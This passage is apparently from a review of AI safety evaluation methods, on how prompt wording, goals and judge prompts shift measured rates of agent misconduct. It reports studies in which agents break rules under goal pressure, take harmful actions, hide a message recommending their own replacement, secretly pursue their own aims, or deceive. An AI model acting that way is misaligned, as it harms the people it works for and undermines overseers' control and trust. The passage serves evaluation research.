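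Each scenario has two wordings. The mandated version tells the agent to make sure of the result, while the incentivized version only mentions that the result would be valuable. GPT-OSS-120B broke the rules in 45.0% of mandated scenarios and 27.5% of incentivized ones. GPT-5.5 broke them less often in mandated scenarios (17.5%) than in incentivized ones (25.0%). Across all 12 models, the outcome differed between the two wordings in 80 of 473 pairs. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each model attempted each version only once.

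*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a wider range in scenarios where the agent chooses between acceptable and harmful actions. With an explicit goal and no ethical guidance, the rate of harmful outcomes was 70.3%. It fell to 44.2% when the goal was only implied and rose to 98.7% when the prompt asked for utilitarian reasoning. The rate was 57.6% when the agent was told that it was responsible for the outcome, and 76.9% when the user was responsible. These rates are high partly because the researchers designed the scenarios as sharp dilemmas and gave the agent ready-made tools for the harmful actions.

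*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) varied a rule about buying from environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 instead of $2,800. The table shows how often five of the 12 models tested chose a certified supplier.

| Wording of the rule | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM 4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
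| Command | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Command plus a small, unlikely fine | 100% | 93% | 100% | 34% | 62% |
| Neutral fact | 96% | 93% | 60% | 40% | 19% |
| Optional, with a large, likely fine | 100% | 71% | 68% | 18% | 27% |

Ten of the 12 models complied every time with the plain command, so a test with only that wording would have made them look equally reliable. But the wordings differ in meaning, and an agent that buys from an uncertified supplier when the prompt says the rule is optional hasn't necessarily broken it. The wording with a small fine is a cleaner test because the rule stays mandatory, and Gemini's compliance still fell by 66 points. Huyut found that an impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets had a much smaller effect, raising violations from 8.8% to 9.7% (p = 0.09).

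Rodríguez Salgado (2026) reports an even larger change in *History Anchors*. When the context already contained harmful actions, adding one sentence to the system prompt raised the share of unsafe choices from zero to more than 90% in several leading models.

### Which changes in wording matter most

Two larger studies separately varied many features of the prompt and situation. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where an agent might, for example, hide a message recommending its own replacement. They collected more than 600,000 samples and estimated how each of 12 factors changed the odds of such behavior. If the behavior has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%.

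The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and what people wanted, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The date and the labels for the model's reasoning had little effect. The score can overstate how badly a model behaves under a goal conflict. In one workplace, recent Claude models failed to send an urgent email as instructed, often because they first asked the user for clarification.

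Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, also found that an explicit long-term goal was the strongest influence on whether agents secretly pursued aims of their own. Their design probably exaggerates this effect. They first ran scenarios with such a goal and a hint to pursue it, and kept only those in which at least one model misbehaved. Some of that misbehavior would have occurred by chance, so rates would tend to fall in later tests even if removing the goal made no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing combinations of factors at random while developing their tests.

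#### Noise and the judge's own prompt

As with paraphrased tasks, testers have to repeat the original wording to find out how much behavior varies by chance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) does this for harmful requests and attributes only the variation beyond that to wording. It finds that testing with only the standard wording misses unsafe behavior that other wordings reveal.

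Counting changed answers can be misleading without a baseline for how often answers change by chance. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), many deceptive answers became honest when the researchers paraphrased the scenario, while honest answers rarely became deceptive. This could mean that deceptive answers are more sensitive to wording, but rare answers also change more often by chance. If every answer had a 10% chance of being deceptive, whatever the wording, 90% of deceptive answers would become honest on a second try and 10% of honest ones would become deceptive.

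The instructions given to a judge model also affect test results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 prompts for the same judge. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these prompts. Up to 20 percentage points of that difference came from rewording prompts that had the same structure.

### What a single rate can support

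A single rate can show that a model misbehaves in a particular setup, and whether it does so more often there than another model or an earlier version, but not how often it will misbehave in use. Li and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used to estimate that, because their scenarios are a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary work. In two of the scenarios, the agent had almost the same statistical task, but the average rate of misconduct was 66.7% when it was preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when it was preparing a grant renewal.

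Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules in these 40 scenarios, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. The 95% confidence interval extends to 8.8% per scenario, because a model with that failure rate would still have a 2.5% chance of showing no failures in 40 scenarios ((1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025). This interval applies only to scenarios and wordings like those tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to study how behavior changes when one factor changes, rather than absolute rates. Such comparisons help explain the behavior. If an agent hides messages only when they threaten it with replacement, self-preservation is a more plausible cause than if it hides all kinds of messages. But a company deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know the absolute rate, because doubling a rate of 5% matters much more than doubling a rate of one in a million.

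### The average or the worst case

The average over prompts is the right summary if the tester knows roughly how often each prompt will occur and wants to predict the total number of incidents. If wording w makes up a share q(w) of use and has a violation rate r(w), the expected violation rate is the sum of q(w) × r(w) over all wordings. Weighting every tested wording equally assumes they are equally common, which is rarely true.

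Averaging results over different wordings works better for users' requests than for system prompts. A bank's assistant receives thousands of differently worded requests but may have only one system prompt. Suppose that a model breaks a rule 1% of the time with nine system prompts and 50% of the time with a tenth. The average is 5.9%, but an assistant using any one of these prompts would break the rule either 1% or 50% of the time. A company should test the model with the system prompt and harness it plans to use, and test again when it changes either.

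The worst case is more useful when a single violation would be very harmful, or when people can choose their wording to get around a rule. Measuring it requires a clearly defined set of prompts. If the set includes every possible instruction, the worst rate may be close to 100% for almost any model, and it would be a poor guide to normal use.

The highest violation rate among several wordings is partly due to chance, as is the best score among several prompts. If the true violation rate is 5% with each of 20 wordings and a tester makes 40 attempts with each, the highest measured rate will be about 12% on average, so the tester should test the worst wording again. If a developer reports the average, the range, the retested worst case and the prompts, readers can use whichever figure fits their situation.
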